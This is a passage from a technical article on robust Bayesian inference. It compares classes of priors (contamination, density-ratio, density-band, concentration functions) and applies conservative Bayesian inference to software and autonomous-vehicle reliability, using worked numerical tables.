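All these ranges take the likelihood as given. Results by Nariankadu Shyamalkumar from 2000, which Ruggeri also reproduces, test that assumption. The base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is 0.1. The measurement X is either normal with mean θ and variance 1, or Cauchy with center θ and scale 0.675. The scale makes the middle half of the measurements equally spread out under both models, but the Cauchy model produces very large errors far more often. The posterior mean of θ has these ranges:

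| Observed x | Data model | Any q | q symmetric and unimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal | 0.93 to 1.45 | 0.97 to 1.12 |
| 2 | Cauchy | 0.86 to 1.38 | 0.86 to 1.02 |
| 4 | Normal | 1.85 to 4.48 | 1.96 to 3.34 |
| 4 | Cauchy | 0.52 to 3.30 | 0.57 to 1.62 |
| 6 | Normal | 2.61 to 8.48 | 2.87 to 5.87 |
| 6 | Cauchy | 0.20 to 5.54 | 0.33 to 2.88 |

At x = 2, the data model hardly matters. At x = 4, with symmetric and unimodal contaminations, the ranges of the posterior mean under the two models do not overlap. For every prior in the class, the posterior mean is at least 1.96 under the normal model and at most 1.62 under the Cauchy model.

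The heavy tails here have the opposite effect from those in the opening example, where a Cauchy prior had less influence when the measurement was surprising. Here they reduce the measurement's influence, because under a Cauchy model x = 6 can be a large error, with θ still near zero. The lower ends for the Cauchy model are smaller at x = 6 than at x = 4, so a more extreme measurement can pull the estimate less.

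Restricting q makes this disagreement easier to miss. When q is arbitrary, the two ranges at x = 4 overlap between 1.85 and 3.30, and both are wide enough for the analyst to notice the imprecision. When q is symmetric and unimodal, each range looks reasonably precise, but only because the analyst has left the tails of the data model out of the comparison. Shyamalkumar's numbers support Pericchi's view that imprecision in the data model often matters more than imprecision in the prior.

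### Choosing one prior from the class

Besides reporting a range over a contamination class, one can use the data to select a single prior from it, and Berger and Berliner gave more attention to this second use. They choose the prior under which the observed data were most probable, called the Type-II maximum likelihood prior, a name that comes from Good. The method applies maximum likelihood to the choice of prior rather than to the value of θ. *Robust linear static panel data models using ε-contamination* (Baltagi, Bresson and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage in which Berger and Berliner called it the most common way "of selecting a hopefully robust prior".

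Since π0 and ε are fixed, we only have to find the q that maximizes m(x | q). The posterior is then the usual mixture of the posteriors under π0 and under this q.

Baltagi and colleagues apply this to panel data, which follow the same people or firms over time. Their estimate is a weighted average of the Bayesian estimate under the base prior and an "empirical Bayes" estimate, whose prior has parameters estimated from the data. They require the contaminating prior to be at least as spread out as the base prior, so it cannot concentrate at a single point. They argue that their method extracts more information from the data than an analysis with one fixed prior, and their simulations support this claim.

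The standard objection is that the method uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. A prior chosen because it fits the data will tend to make them look more conclusive than they are. The running example shows how serious this can be. The table gives the posterior mean and variance of θ with ε = 0.1:

| Prior | x = 3: mean | x = 3: variance | x = 5: mean | x = 5: variance |
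|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prior | 2.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Type-II choice, any q | 2.46 | 0.61 | 4.88 | 0.24 |
| Type-II choice, q symmetric and unimodal | 2.14 | 0.75 | 4.38 | 1.21 |

If q can be any distribution, the best choice is a point mass at the measurement. At x = 5, the posterior then gives 93% probability to the measurement having no error. The posterior variance falls from 0.67 to 0.24, so the reported uncertainty shrinks when the data strongly contradict the prior.

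Requiring q to be symmetric and unimodal prevents this. The selected contamination is then uniform between about −4.1 and 4.1 at x = 3, and between about −6.4 and 6.4 at x = 5. The estimate still moves toward the measurement, but the variance now grows with the conflict between prior and measurement, as it should. The analysis still uses the data twice, because they set the width of the uniform distribution, but a wide uniform distribution is far less informative than a point mass.

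When the data agree with the base prior, the restriction does not prevent spikes. For any x between −1 and 1 in the running example, the best symmetric, unimodal q is a point mass at zero, so the selected prior puts more probability on θ = 0 than the base prior does. The objection is also weaker when many similar units share one prior, because each unit then has little influence on the prior used to analyze it, which is not the case with one measurement and one unknown.

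The ranges have a related weakness, because the prior at the end of a range may have predicted the data very badly, and a decision based on the worst case would then depend on that prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* avoids this by considering only changes to the prior that leave the marginal likelihood unchanged. It does so for models in which even unlimited data would not determine the unknown quantity, so part of the prior's influence never disappears. *Applications and Limitations of Robust Bayesian Bounds and Type II MLE* (Bayarri and Berger, 1994) treats ranges and the Type-II method together, and presents three examples of the limitations of robust analysis alongside three successful applications, one of which is the detection of outliers.

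## Density-ratio and density-band classes

A contamination class limits how much probability can move, so point masses have to be handled separately. Another approach is to limit the prior density at every value of θ. Any finite upper limit on the density excludes point masses, including the ones that produce Huber's ranges.

### Stable estimation

The idea goes back to a theorem on when data make the details of a prior irrelevant, which Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage published in 1963 under the name "stable estimation". Savage had explained the reasoning, which he called "precise measurement", in the lecture *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, published in 1962.

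Savage gives the example of a person who is holding a potato and has only a vague idea of its weight. This person could not draw a prior density but, if told that the weight was either 146 or 147 grams, would accept nearly even odds, so the density must be nearly the same at both weights. Savage supposes that the density varies by at most a few percent over any 10-gram stretch between 100 and 300 grams, and that it is nowhere more than 1,000 times its smallest value in that range.

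A balance whose error has a standard deviation of 1 gram now reads 174.3 grams. The likelihood is almost zero for values more than 5 grams from the reading, and the prior is almost constant within that range. The posterior is therefore close to a normal distribution with mean 174.3 and standard deviation 1, as it would be if the prior were flat.

The 1963 theorem gives error bounds for this approximation. It applies when the data strongly favor some region B, the prior density on B stays between some value φ and (1 + β)φ with β small, and the prior density elsewhere does not exceed a stated large multiple of φ. The value of φ can remain unknown because it cancels in Bayes' theorem. Under a flat prior, the interval from 172.34 to 176.26 grams has posterior probability 0.95. If "a few percent" means 3%, the interval's posterior probability is between 0.948 and 0.951 for every prior that meets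 the conditions.

The conditions can fail if the person weighed a potato yesterday and thinks this may be the same one, because the prior then has a sharp peak at yesterday's weight. A peak close to 174.3 makes the density far from constant on B. Savage warns that if the peak is 4 or 5 grams away, the density there may be too high for the approximation to hold.

Pericchi counts stable estimation among the first classes of priors, although the class is defined only after the data arrive, because B depends on them. In *A Robust Bayesian Look at the Theory of Precise Measurement*, Moreno, Pericchi and Kadane (1999) describe the priors that stable estimation covers as a band of measures and tighten the original error bounds.

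Kadane and Chuang (1976), in *Stable Decision Problems*, note that the 1963 criterion is closeness of the posterior densities, and ask whether close opinions lead to equally good decisions. Under squared-error loss on the whole line, they may not. Suppose an opinion about θ has finite variance, and a share 1/n of its probability is moved to the value θ = n. As n grows, the new opinion converges to the old one, but its mean approaches a value one unit higher. Reporting the old mean therefore adds an expected loss that approaches 1. Limits on the density over the whole line can exclude such distant masses.

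### Bounds with and without rescaling

Such limits are what DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, introduced. They take a lower function L(θ) and an upper function U(θ), and consider everything in between, whether or not its total is 1. Dividing each of these measures by its total gives the density-ratio class, which contains every prior π for which some positive constant c satisfies

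L(θ) ≤ cπ(θ) ≤ U(θ) for every θ.

Where L is positive, a prior density π belongs to the density-ratio class exactly when π(θ)/π(θ′) is at most U(θ)/L(θ′) for every pair of values θ and θ′ (Walter, 2014, *Density Ratio Class Models and Imprecision*). The bounds therefore restrict only the ratios of the density at different values, so multiplying L and U by the same positive number leaves the class unchanged.

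Lavine drops the constant. The density-band class contains the priors that satisfy L(θ) ≤ π(θ) ≤ U(θ) as they stand, with total probability 1.

The two classes differ most when L = π0 and U = 2π0. The density-band class then contains only π0, since a density that never falls below π0 and integrates to 1 must equal π0. The density-ratio class has infinitely many members, including the density obtained by doubling π0 above zero, leaving it unchanged below zero and dividing by the new total of 1.5. Under the running base prior, this raises the probability that θ is positive from 1/2 to 2/3.

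A density band must extend both below and above the base prior π0 to contain any other prior. Let the lower bound be L = π0/2 and the upper bound be U = 2π0. An event with base probability 0.95 can then have any prior probability from 0.9 to 0.975. The minimum is 0.9 because the upper bound lets the 5% probability outside the event double to 10%, but no more. In the density-ratio class with the same bounds, the range is 0.826 to 0.987, because U is four times L and the odds of the event can therefore rise or fall by a factor of four from their value under π0.

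Lavine observes that every density-band class is also a contamination class with a restricted q. The band from 0.5π0 to 2π0 corresponds to ε = 0.5, where q can have any density up to 3π0. Half the prior is therefore in doubt, but q cannot put much mass on a region that has little probability under π0.

### The posterior range

The rescaling constant makes density-ratio classes easy to work with. The posterior odds on an event A are the integral of fπ over A divided by its integral outside A, where f is the likelihood. Multiplying π by c changes both integrals by the same factor, so cπ gives the same odds as π. To make the odds as high as possible, set cπ equal to U inside A and to L outside. The two choices do not interfere, because nothing fixes the total. Hence

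upper = 1 / [1 + ∫_(outside A) L f dθ / ∫_A U f dθ].

Swapping L and U gives the other end:

lower = 1 / [1 + ∫_(outside A) U f dθ / ∫_A L f dθ].

These formulas give the potato range when L = 1 and U = 1.03 on B, and L = 0 and U = 1,000 elsewhere.

Other posterior quantities have extreme priors of the same kind. The posterior mean is highest when the prior gives as much weight as possible to values of θ above that mean and as little as possible to values below it. This prior therefore follows U above a cutoff and L below it, and the cutoff equals the highest posterior mean.

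Such a prior jumps at the cutoff or at the edge of A, so it is hard to defend as anyone's opinion. Bose, in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, keeps the density-ratio bounds but also requires the prior to be symmetric and unimodal. Finding the extremes then requires a numerical search, whose size depends on the number of peaks and troughs in a certain function of the likelihood. Bose reports that these results do not extend well to several parameters, and uses mixtures of simple distributions for that case.

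### A constant ratio

In the simplest density-ratio class, L = π0 and U = kπ0 for a constant k. The posterior odds on any event then lie between 1/k and k times their value under the base prior π0.

If k = 2 and the base posterior probability is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, the odds range from 9.5 to 38 and the probability from 0.905 to 0.974. The doctor who put the chance of disease between 0.5% and 2% was using almost exactly this class, since halving and doubling the odds on a 1% chance gives 0.50% and 1.98%.

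This calculation does not depend on the measurement. In the running example, the 95% interval has a probability between 0.905 and 0.974 at x = 1, 3 and 5, although at x = 5 the interval excludes the measurement. The posterior mean can likewise move by up to 0.276 base posterior standard deviations in either direction, which is 0.23 here for any x. At x = 5, the highest posterior mean in the class is 3.56.

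This class does not reveal prior–data conflict because all its members have tails like those of the base prior. Lavine notes this for bounds proportional to π0. The ratio of a Cauchy density to a normal one grows without limit, so no value of k is large enough to admit the Cauchy prior from the opening example, under which a surprising measurement outweighed the prior. The upper bound is also zero wherever the base density is zero. If the base prior for a success rate stops at 0.5, every prior in the class rules out a rate of 0.6, and no data can change that. This limitation matters for rare events, whose probability may depend on values of θ that the base prior neglected.

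The range from Lavine's density band also widens little when the data conflict with the prior. With bounds π0/2 and 2π0, the interval's posterior probability runs from 0.830 to 0.983 at x = 1 and from 0.827 to 0.987 at x = 3. Every prior in the band also belongs to the density-ratio class with k = 4, whose range is 0.826 to 0.987 for any x, so conflict cannot widen the band's range beyond that. The band is also a contamination class with ε = 0.5 and a restricted q. If q were arbitrary, Huber's lower bound at x = 3 would be 0.13, so a value of ε means little unless the allowed q are also specified.

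### What Bayes' theorem does to the class

DeRobertis and Hartigan found that Bayes' theorem turns an interval of prior measures into a similar interval of posterior measures. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that L ≤ cπ ≤ U. Multiply by the likelihood:

L f ≤ c f π ≤ U f.

Since fπ equals m(x | π) times the posterior density, multiplying the posterior density by the constant c·m(x | π) gives a function between Lf and Uf. Every posterior therefore belongs to the density-ratio class with bounds Lf and Uf. Conversely, if f is positive everywhere and U has a finite integral, dividing a member of that class by f and rescaling gives a prior in the original class. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is unchanged, since Uf / Lf = U/L.

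The density-band class lacks this property. Its members have different marginal likelihoods, so dividing by m(x | π) scales each posterior by a different factor, and fixed limits on the prior density do not become fixed limits on the posterior density.

Because the ratio k stays fixed as data arrive, Walter concludes that no amount of data removes the prior imprecision measured by k, though the range of a posterior mean does shrink with the posterior standard deviation. Frank Coolen's models let k fall toward 1 as the sample grows, but Walter points out that they do not update each prior by Bayes' theorem.

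*Isoseparation and Robustness in Finite Parameter Bayesian Inference* (Smith and Rigat, 2008) expresses the same fact as a distance between two densities. The distance is the difference between the largest and smallest values, over θ, of the logarithm of their ratio. Updating multiplies both densities by the same positive likelihood, which cancels in the ratio, so the two posteriors are exactly as far apart as the priors were. The class with constant ratio k contains the priors within a distance log k of π0.

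The distance is so strict that the class contains no normal prior other than the base prior, for any k. For example, the log ratio of the base prior in the running example to a normal prior with the same variance and mean 0.1 is a sloping straight line, so the distance between them is infinite. Smith and Rigat therefore measure the distance over small regions. Between θ = 0.40 and θ = 3.60, which contains most of the posterior probability at x = 3, the ratio of these two priors changes by a factor of only 1.17. Two priors that are close locally can give close posteriors even when they differ greatly elsewhere, provided the base prior has suitable tails.

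Wasserman (1992), in *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors*, studied which other operations leave these classes unchanged. According to Smith and Rigat, Wasserman requires a neighborhood to remain the same under any measurable relabeling of θ. A class with a constant ratio bound meets this requirement because its condition compares the probabilities of events and doesn't depend on the distance between values of θ. The bound also holds after one parameter is integrated out, because if a joint density is everywhere between a and ka times the base density, its marginal is between a and ka times the base marginal. The local version is not invariant, because a relabeling can move neighboring values far apart. Smith and Rigat consider Wasserman's requirement inappropriate for ordinary parametric models, where the distance between parameter values is meaningful.

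The contamination class with arbitrary q passes two of these tests, because relabeling θ or averaging out one parameter turns (1 − ε)π0 + εq into another mixture with the same ε. It fails the updating test. In any such class with a smooth base distribution, every single point has the same maximum probability, ε. But with ε = 0.1, after the measurement x = 1, the maximum posterior probability is 19% at θ = 1 and 0.25% at θ = 4, so the set of posteriors is not a contamination class.

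### Linearization

Density bands have no formula as simple as the one above, because raising the density in one place requires lowering it in another. The posterior expectation of a quantity g(θ) is a ratio of two integrals that both contain the prior, so maximizing it directly is awkward. Lavine's method solves a series of easier problems instead.

Choose a trial value q, here a number and no longer a contaminating distribution. The posterior expectation exceeds q exactly when

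∫ h(θ) π(θ) dθ > 0, with h(θ) = (g(θ) − q) f(x | θ).

This integral is linear in π, so averaging two priors averages their integrals. To find the upper end of the posterior range, start with an interval that contains it and proceed as follows:

1. Let q be the midpoint of the interval and compute h.
2. Set the prior to U where h is highest and to L elsewhere, with the cutoff chosen so that the total probability is 1.
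3. If the integral of h under this prior is positive, the upper end lies above q. Otherwise it lies at or below q.
4. Keep the half of the interval that contains the upper end, and repeat.

Ten rounds locate a posterior probability to within 0.001. Lavine, Larry Wasserman and Robert Wolpert later developed the approach for other classes and called it linearization. For a contamination class with arbitrary q, step 2 puts the lump where h is highest.

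Suppose that a process has succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, the base prior for its success rate is uniform, and the density may be anything from half to double the base density. Under the base prior, the next trial succeeds with probability 0.5. If the density is doubled on part of the interval from 0 to 1 and halved on the rest, the doubled part must cover exactly a third of the interval for the density to integrate to 1. The probability of success on the next trial is highest when that third runs from about 0.58 to 0.91, which gives 0.577, close to the 0.580 that Lavine printed. Rates above 0.91 would favor success more strongly, but they make five failures in ten trials so improbable that extra prior weight there has almost no effect.

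Lavine also put density bands around the data model. In one example, the observations are approximately exponential and the first is 1. Under the base prior and data model, the probability that the next observation will exceed 1 is 0.444. Letting the prior density vary between half and double its base value raises the upper bound on this probability to 0.573. Allowing the same variation in the density of the observations, with the prior fixed, has a larger effect, raising the upper bound to 0.754. Varying both raises it to 0.829. (The printed table reverses the labels of the two bands, as a direct calculation for the prior alone confirms.)

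### A flat upper bound

A density-ratio class can reflect conflict between the prior and the data if U/L grows away from the center of the base prior. Pericchi and Walley proposed such a class in 1991, in which L is an assessed prior, such as a normal distribution, and U is a flat "noninformative" prior that touches L at L's peak. This choice also avoids the need to assess two complete functions, which Pericchi regards as a serious obstacle to using density-ratio classes.

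In the running example, L is the base prior, a normal density with mean 0 and variance 2, and U is constant at 0.282, the height of L at zero. A prior belongs to the class if its density is highest at θ = 0 and is at least exp(−θ²/4) times that height at every θ. Wider normal distributions centered at zero qualify, as does a Cauchy distribution centered at zero with scale 2. The ratio U/L is 1 at θ = 0, 3.6 at θ = 2.27 and 26 at θ = 3.60. Updating leaves these ratios unchanged, but a surprising measurement moves the posterior to values of θ where the ratio is large.

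The table compares the posterior probability of the base 95% interval across the classes:

| Class | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.1, any q | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.552 to 0.973 | 0.07 to 0.996 |
| Density ratio, k = 2 | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.905 to 0.974 |
| Density band, π0/2 to 2π0 | 0.830 to 0.983 | 0.827 to 0.987 | 0.826 to 0.987 |
| Normal L, flat U | 0.836 to 0.962 | 0.383 to 0.988 | 0.02 to 0.999 |

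The classes give similar ranges at x = 1. At x = 5, the interval's chance of containing θ is at least 90% under the constant-ratio class but can be as low as 2% under the class with a flat upper bound. Someone choosing between the classes from their ranges at x = 1 alone would not see this difference.

The flat upper bound does not guard against every error in the base prior. Because L and U touch at zero, every prior in the class must have its mode there, as Walter notes. The class allows for a base prior that is too concentrated but excludes normal priors narrower than the base. Before any measurement, the class barely constrains the size of θ, because U has infinite area and the lower prior probability of any bounded interval is therefore zero. One measurement at x = 1 raises the lower probability of the 95% interval to 0.836.

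### Bounds on cumulative probabilities

A distribution band looks similar to a density band but behaves quite differently. It requires the cumulative distribution function F(t), the probability that θ is at most t, to lie between two given curves. Experts may find these limits easier to state than limits on a density, since they apply directly to probabilities, such as the probability that θ is at most 2.

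Limits on F do not limit the density, because F can jump as long as it stays between the bounding curves. Suppose F may differ from the base cumulative probability by at most 0.05 at every t. A prior can then put about 5.5% of its probability exactly at 3.60, using the 0.5% that the base prior had above that point and another 5% from below. It can also move probability within the base 95% interval away from the measurement. At x = 3, the interval's lower posterior probability is 0.47, compared with 0.552 for contamination with ε = 0.1.

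Every prior in the contamination class gives each event at least 90% of its base probability, but a prior in this distribution band need not. For example, a prior that moves each successive 5% of the base probability to a single point stays inside the band but gives probability zero to all the values in between.

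## How each class bounds the probability of a rare failure

The examples so far have mostly concerned intervals that probably contain θ, but safety questions usually concern events that the base distribution makes very unlikely, such as the failure of a braking system. For such events, classes that look about equally cautious can give upper bounds on their probability that differ by a factor of a thousand.

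Ruggeri compares several neighborhoods on an event whose base probability is a tenth of ε. With ε = 0.01, the base probability is 0.001. Three of the neighborhoods limit the gap between the probability π(A) and the base probability π0(A) of every event A:

- Total variation: the gap is at most ε, so the rare event can have any probability from 0 to 0.011.
- Contamination by any q: the bounds derived earlier give 0.00099 to 0.01099.
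- Relative error: the gap is at most ε times the smaller of π0(A) and 1 − π0(A), which gives 0.00099 to 0.00101.

A total variation neighborhood contains every distribution formed by moving up to ε of the base prior's probability from some values of θ to others, whereas contamination removes the same fraction from every region. This difference hardly affects the upper bound for a rare event, but it matters for other questions. In the running example with ε = 0.1, a total variation neighborhood allows the 10% to come from the values of θ that fit the measurement best. The lower posterior probability of the base 95% interval is then 0.841 at x = 1 and 0.342 at x = 3, compared with 0.862 and 0.552 under contamination.

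The relative-error neighborhood is a density band, because its condition holds for every event exactly when the density stays between (1 − ε)π0 and (1 + ε)π0.

### Concentration functions

The concentration function φ covers all three neighborhoods. It compares a distribution π with the base distribution, and φ(x) is the smallest probability that π gives to any event with base probability x. Ruggeri (2010), in *Nonparametric Bayesian robustness*, credits the function to a 1987 paper by Cifarelli and Regazzini. It generalizes the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of total wealth the poorest part of a population holds.

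We compute φ(x) by ranking the values of θ by the ratio of the alternative density to the base density, then collecting those with the lowest ratios until their base probability reaches x. Ruggeri's lecture slides do this for a base density e^(−θ) and an alternative 4θe^(−2θ), both with mean 1. The ratio 4θe^(−θ) is low near zero and far in the tail, so the collected values come from both ends. An event with base probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.216 and 0.559 under the alternative.

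To turn this into a neighborhood, choose a convex, nondecreasing function g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) ≤ 1, and require π(A) ≥ g(π0(A)) for every event A. Applying the same requirement to the complement of A gives the upper bound

π(A) ≤ 1 − g(1 − π0(A)).

Total variation corresponds to g(x) = max(0, x − ε), and contamination to g(x) = (1 − ε)x. For relative error, g(x) is (1 − ε)x up to x = 1/2 and (1 + ε)x − ε above that.

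The upper bound on a rare event's probability depends on g near 1. As the base probability shrinks toward zero, this bound approaches 1 − g(1). Total variation and contamination both have g(1) = 1 − ε, so their upper bounds never fall below ε. When g(1) = 1, the upper bound shrinks along with the base probability, at a rate set by the slope of g at 1. Ruggeri's comparison includes one such class, with g(x) = x², whose slope at 1 is 2. This class can at most double the probability of an event, and it gives the rare event a range from 0.000001 to 0.002.

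### Additive and multiplicative error

Contamination and total variation allow an additive error, since the same amount ε is available to every event. Density-ratio classes and the relative-error neighborhood allow a multiplicative error, which for a rare event is proportional to its base probability. This table gives the highest probability each class allows:

| Class | Base probability 0.001 | Base probability one in a million |
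|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ε = 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010001 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.01, any q | 0.01099 | 0.010001 |
| Density ratio, k = 10 | 0.0099 | 0.00001 |
| Relative error, ε = 0.01 | 0.00101 | 0.00000101 |

At a base probability of 0.001, contamination and the density-ratio class give almost the same upper bound on the probability of failure. At one in a million, the contamination bound is 1,000 times as high as the density-ratio bound, and the density-ratio class would need k of about 10,000 to match it.

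The choice of class depends on what the analyst doubts. A multiplicative class suits an engineer who has listed every way a system can fail but is unsure of the rates, perhaps by a factor of ten. If the list may be incomplete, the base probability does not account for the missing entries, and there is no reason to expect the error to be proportional to it. An additive class allows for such an omission, but it gives the same allowance to every event, including physically impossible ones, unless the analyst restricts q.

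### The largest ε that meets a required bound

Suppose that a regulator requires the probability of failure to be at most δ, and that the base distribution puts it at p0. The contamination class meets the requirement if (1 − ε)p0 + ε ≤ δ, or

ε ≤ (δ − p0) / (1 − p0).

If p0 is above δ, no ε keeps the upper bound on the failure's probability at or below δ. If p0 is one in a million and δ is one in 100,000, ε can be at most about nine in a million. For a density-ratio class, k can be at most the odds at δ divided by the odds at p0, which is about 10 here.

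The analyst's doubt about the base distribution, ε, cannot exceed δ, the failure probability that the regulator will accept, even if that distribution makes failure impossible. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, cite the usual standard for catastrophic failures of aircraft equipment, a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour. With arbitrary contaminations, an analyst could claim to meet this standard only by being at least 99.9999999% sure of the base distribution, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would justify such confidence.

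The upper bound comes from a q under which failure is certain. A single success rules that q out, so even a little failure-free operation lowers the bound considerably.

### What failure-free trials add

Let θ now be the chance that a system fails on any one trial. The base prior puts all its probability on θ = 0, and q can be any distribution. The system then completes n independent trials without failing, which has probability (1 − θ)^n for a given θ and probability 1 under the base prior.

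By the averaging argument for contamination classes, we only need to consider a q that puts all its probability on one value of θ. Failure on the next trial then has probability

εθ(1 − θ)^n / [(1 − ε) + ε(1 − θ)^n].

A large θ makes the next trial dangerous but could hardly have produced n successes, whereas a very small θ explains the successes but poses little danger. When ε is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the expression is largest near θ = 1/(n + 1), where about one failure would have been expected. A system with that θ still has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of surviving all n trials. The upper probability of failure is therefore about ε × (1/e) × (1/n), or ε/(en). For ε = 0.01, the exact maximum is as follows:

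| Failure-free trials | Worst value of θ | Upper probability of failure on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.00035 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000037 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0000037 |

After 1,000 successes, the upper bound is 3.7 in a million. A uniform prior for θ would give about 1,000 in a million from the same data, so the bound is low mostly because of the 99% prior probability that failure is impossible. With ε = 0.5, the upper bound rises to 280 in a million.

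A total variation neighborhood gives the same figures, because a distribution is within ε of the base prior exactly when it puts probability at least 1 − ε on θ = 0. A density-ratio class around this base prior contains only the base prior, so its upper probability of failure is 0 before and after the trials.

After one failure, the upper probability of another is 1, however many successes came before. This is because a failure has probability zero under the base prior, so all the posterior probability goes to q. The result depends on that probability being exactly zero. If the base prior instead puts all its probability on θ being one in a million, the upper probability is 4.7 in a million after 1,000 successes, and 0.0018 if a failure follows them.

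### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers developed this kind of calculation as "conservative Bayesian inference", which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the features of the prior that the evidence supports, then finds the prior with those features that gives the worst posterior answer. Unlike in a robust analysis, the assessor checks only whether the worst end of the posterior range is acceptable.

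Strigini and Povyakalo start from the probability that a program contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. They leave the rest of the prior arbitrary and prove that the worst-case prior is concentrated on two points, zero and a single positive failure probability. If the probability of having no such fault is 1 − ε and there is only one future trial, their formula is the one above.

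It also covers longer periods. Suppose a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure of some safety system. If the prior probability that the system has no faults was 0.5, the probability that a fleet of the same size runs another year without a failure is at least 83%. If the prior probability was 0.9, it is at least 97%. As the period grows, this lower bound falls back toward the prior probability that the system has no faults, because a system with no faults never fails.

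Evidence for that probability might be that similar products by the same developers proved fault-free, or that the developers' checks are known to catch most faults. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that nobody can be certain a past product was fault-free, only that years of scrutiny and use revealed no fault. They suggest replacing the exact zero with a very small failure probability, as in the one-in-a-million example. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory used to predict failure-free operation from confidence in fault-freeness.

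### Autonomous vehicles

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of prior knowledge, because no one expects a self-driving car to be free of faults. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A vehicle's developers aim for a rate 100 times lower, and an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that they have achieved it. The assessor also assumes that no vehicle can do better than one fatality in a quadrillion miles, since tires and engines fail too. The class contains every prior that meets these two conditions.

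How many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver? The worst prior puts 90% of its probability exactly at the developers' goal and 10% just above the human rate. A much higher rate would look worse at first, but the fatality-free miles would soon rule it out. The prior odds of 9 to 1 have to rise to 19 to 1, so the required mileage n satisfies

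9 × exp[n × (1.09 − 0.0109) / 100,000,000] = 19,

which gives 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the developers met their goal, the answer is 476 million. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation, which used classical statistics and no prior, put it at 275 million. Being conservative about the shape of the prior can therefore require less testing than using no prior, provided that the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

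The worst prior depends on the question. For the average fatality rate after 69 million miles, the worst prior puts its 10% probability at about 1.5 fatalities per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives an overly optimistic result.

Assumptions about the prior matter much more once there are fatalities. To support a claim of 0.872 fatalities per 100 million miles after 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion. Most of the difference comes from the seemingly harmless assumption about the best achievable rate. Once deaths have occurred, the worst prior has its 90% at that rate, one in a quadrillion, where 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so the evidence counts heavily against that part of the prior. If the best achievable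 rate were one in a trillion, the requirement would fall to about 45 billion miles.

Testing on this scale needs vehicles in public use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose expanding a fleet in stages, so that safe operation at one stage supports the confidence needed for the next while risk stays within an acceptable limit.

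Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general case, in which the assessor gives the prior probability of each of several intervals of θ. One of their examples shows how much a reliability claim can depend on the shape of a convenient prior. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602 demands without failure to claim a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and allows any shape inside each, the requirement rises to 46,861.

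The uniform prior spreads nearly all its probability over high failure rates, which a few thousand successes rule out. The worst prior puts the same probability at about 2.4 failures per 10,000 demands, a rate that takes far more testing to rule out. Neither prior describes what an assessor would believe about safety-critical software, since both give a 99.99% probability to rates above one in 10,000. But the example shows that the shape of the prior alone can produce a tenfold difference when the interval probabilities are the same.

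### When the trials are not independent

These calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same failure probability. Real trials often come in runs that share a road, the weather or a corrupted internal state. In the earlier example with ε = 0.01, suppose the 1,000 trials come in runs of ten, and all ten trials in a run succeed or fail together. The 1,000 successes then count as only 100 independent successes, and the upper probability of failure under new conditions rises from 3.7 in a million to 37 in a million. If all 1,000 trials share the same conditions, they count as one trial, and the upper probability is 2,500 in a million.

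Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, conclude that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Their model has a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The assessor states how likely it is that failures cluster, and the method searches for the worst joint prior for the two unknowns.

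The companion paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this to an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most one in 10,000. As the tests continue without failure, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls. It falls because even a good system should eventually fail, so an extremely long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests all repeat the same easy conditions.

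Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system may be fault-free, but it has a ceiling. If θp is the prior probability of fault-freeness, c the prior probability that failures cluster, and b the claimed bound, the worst-case confidence approaches

θp / [θp + (1 − b)c].

With θp = 0.7, c = 0.1 and a tiny b, this is 87.5%, and no number of further successes can raise it. Successes cannot distinguish a fault-free system from one whose test outcomes are all the same, but isolated failures can, because they show that outcomes vary. So a system with a few scattered failures sometimes ends up with more support than one with a perfect record.

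Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe independence as "only approximate, at best", because a safety monitor makes many decisions in quick succession about the same scene. They are mainly concerned with logs that record a failure but not whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They find that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously.

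### When the operating conditions change

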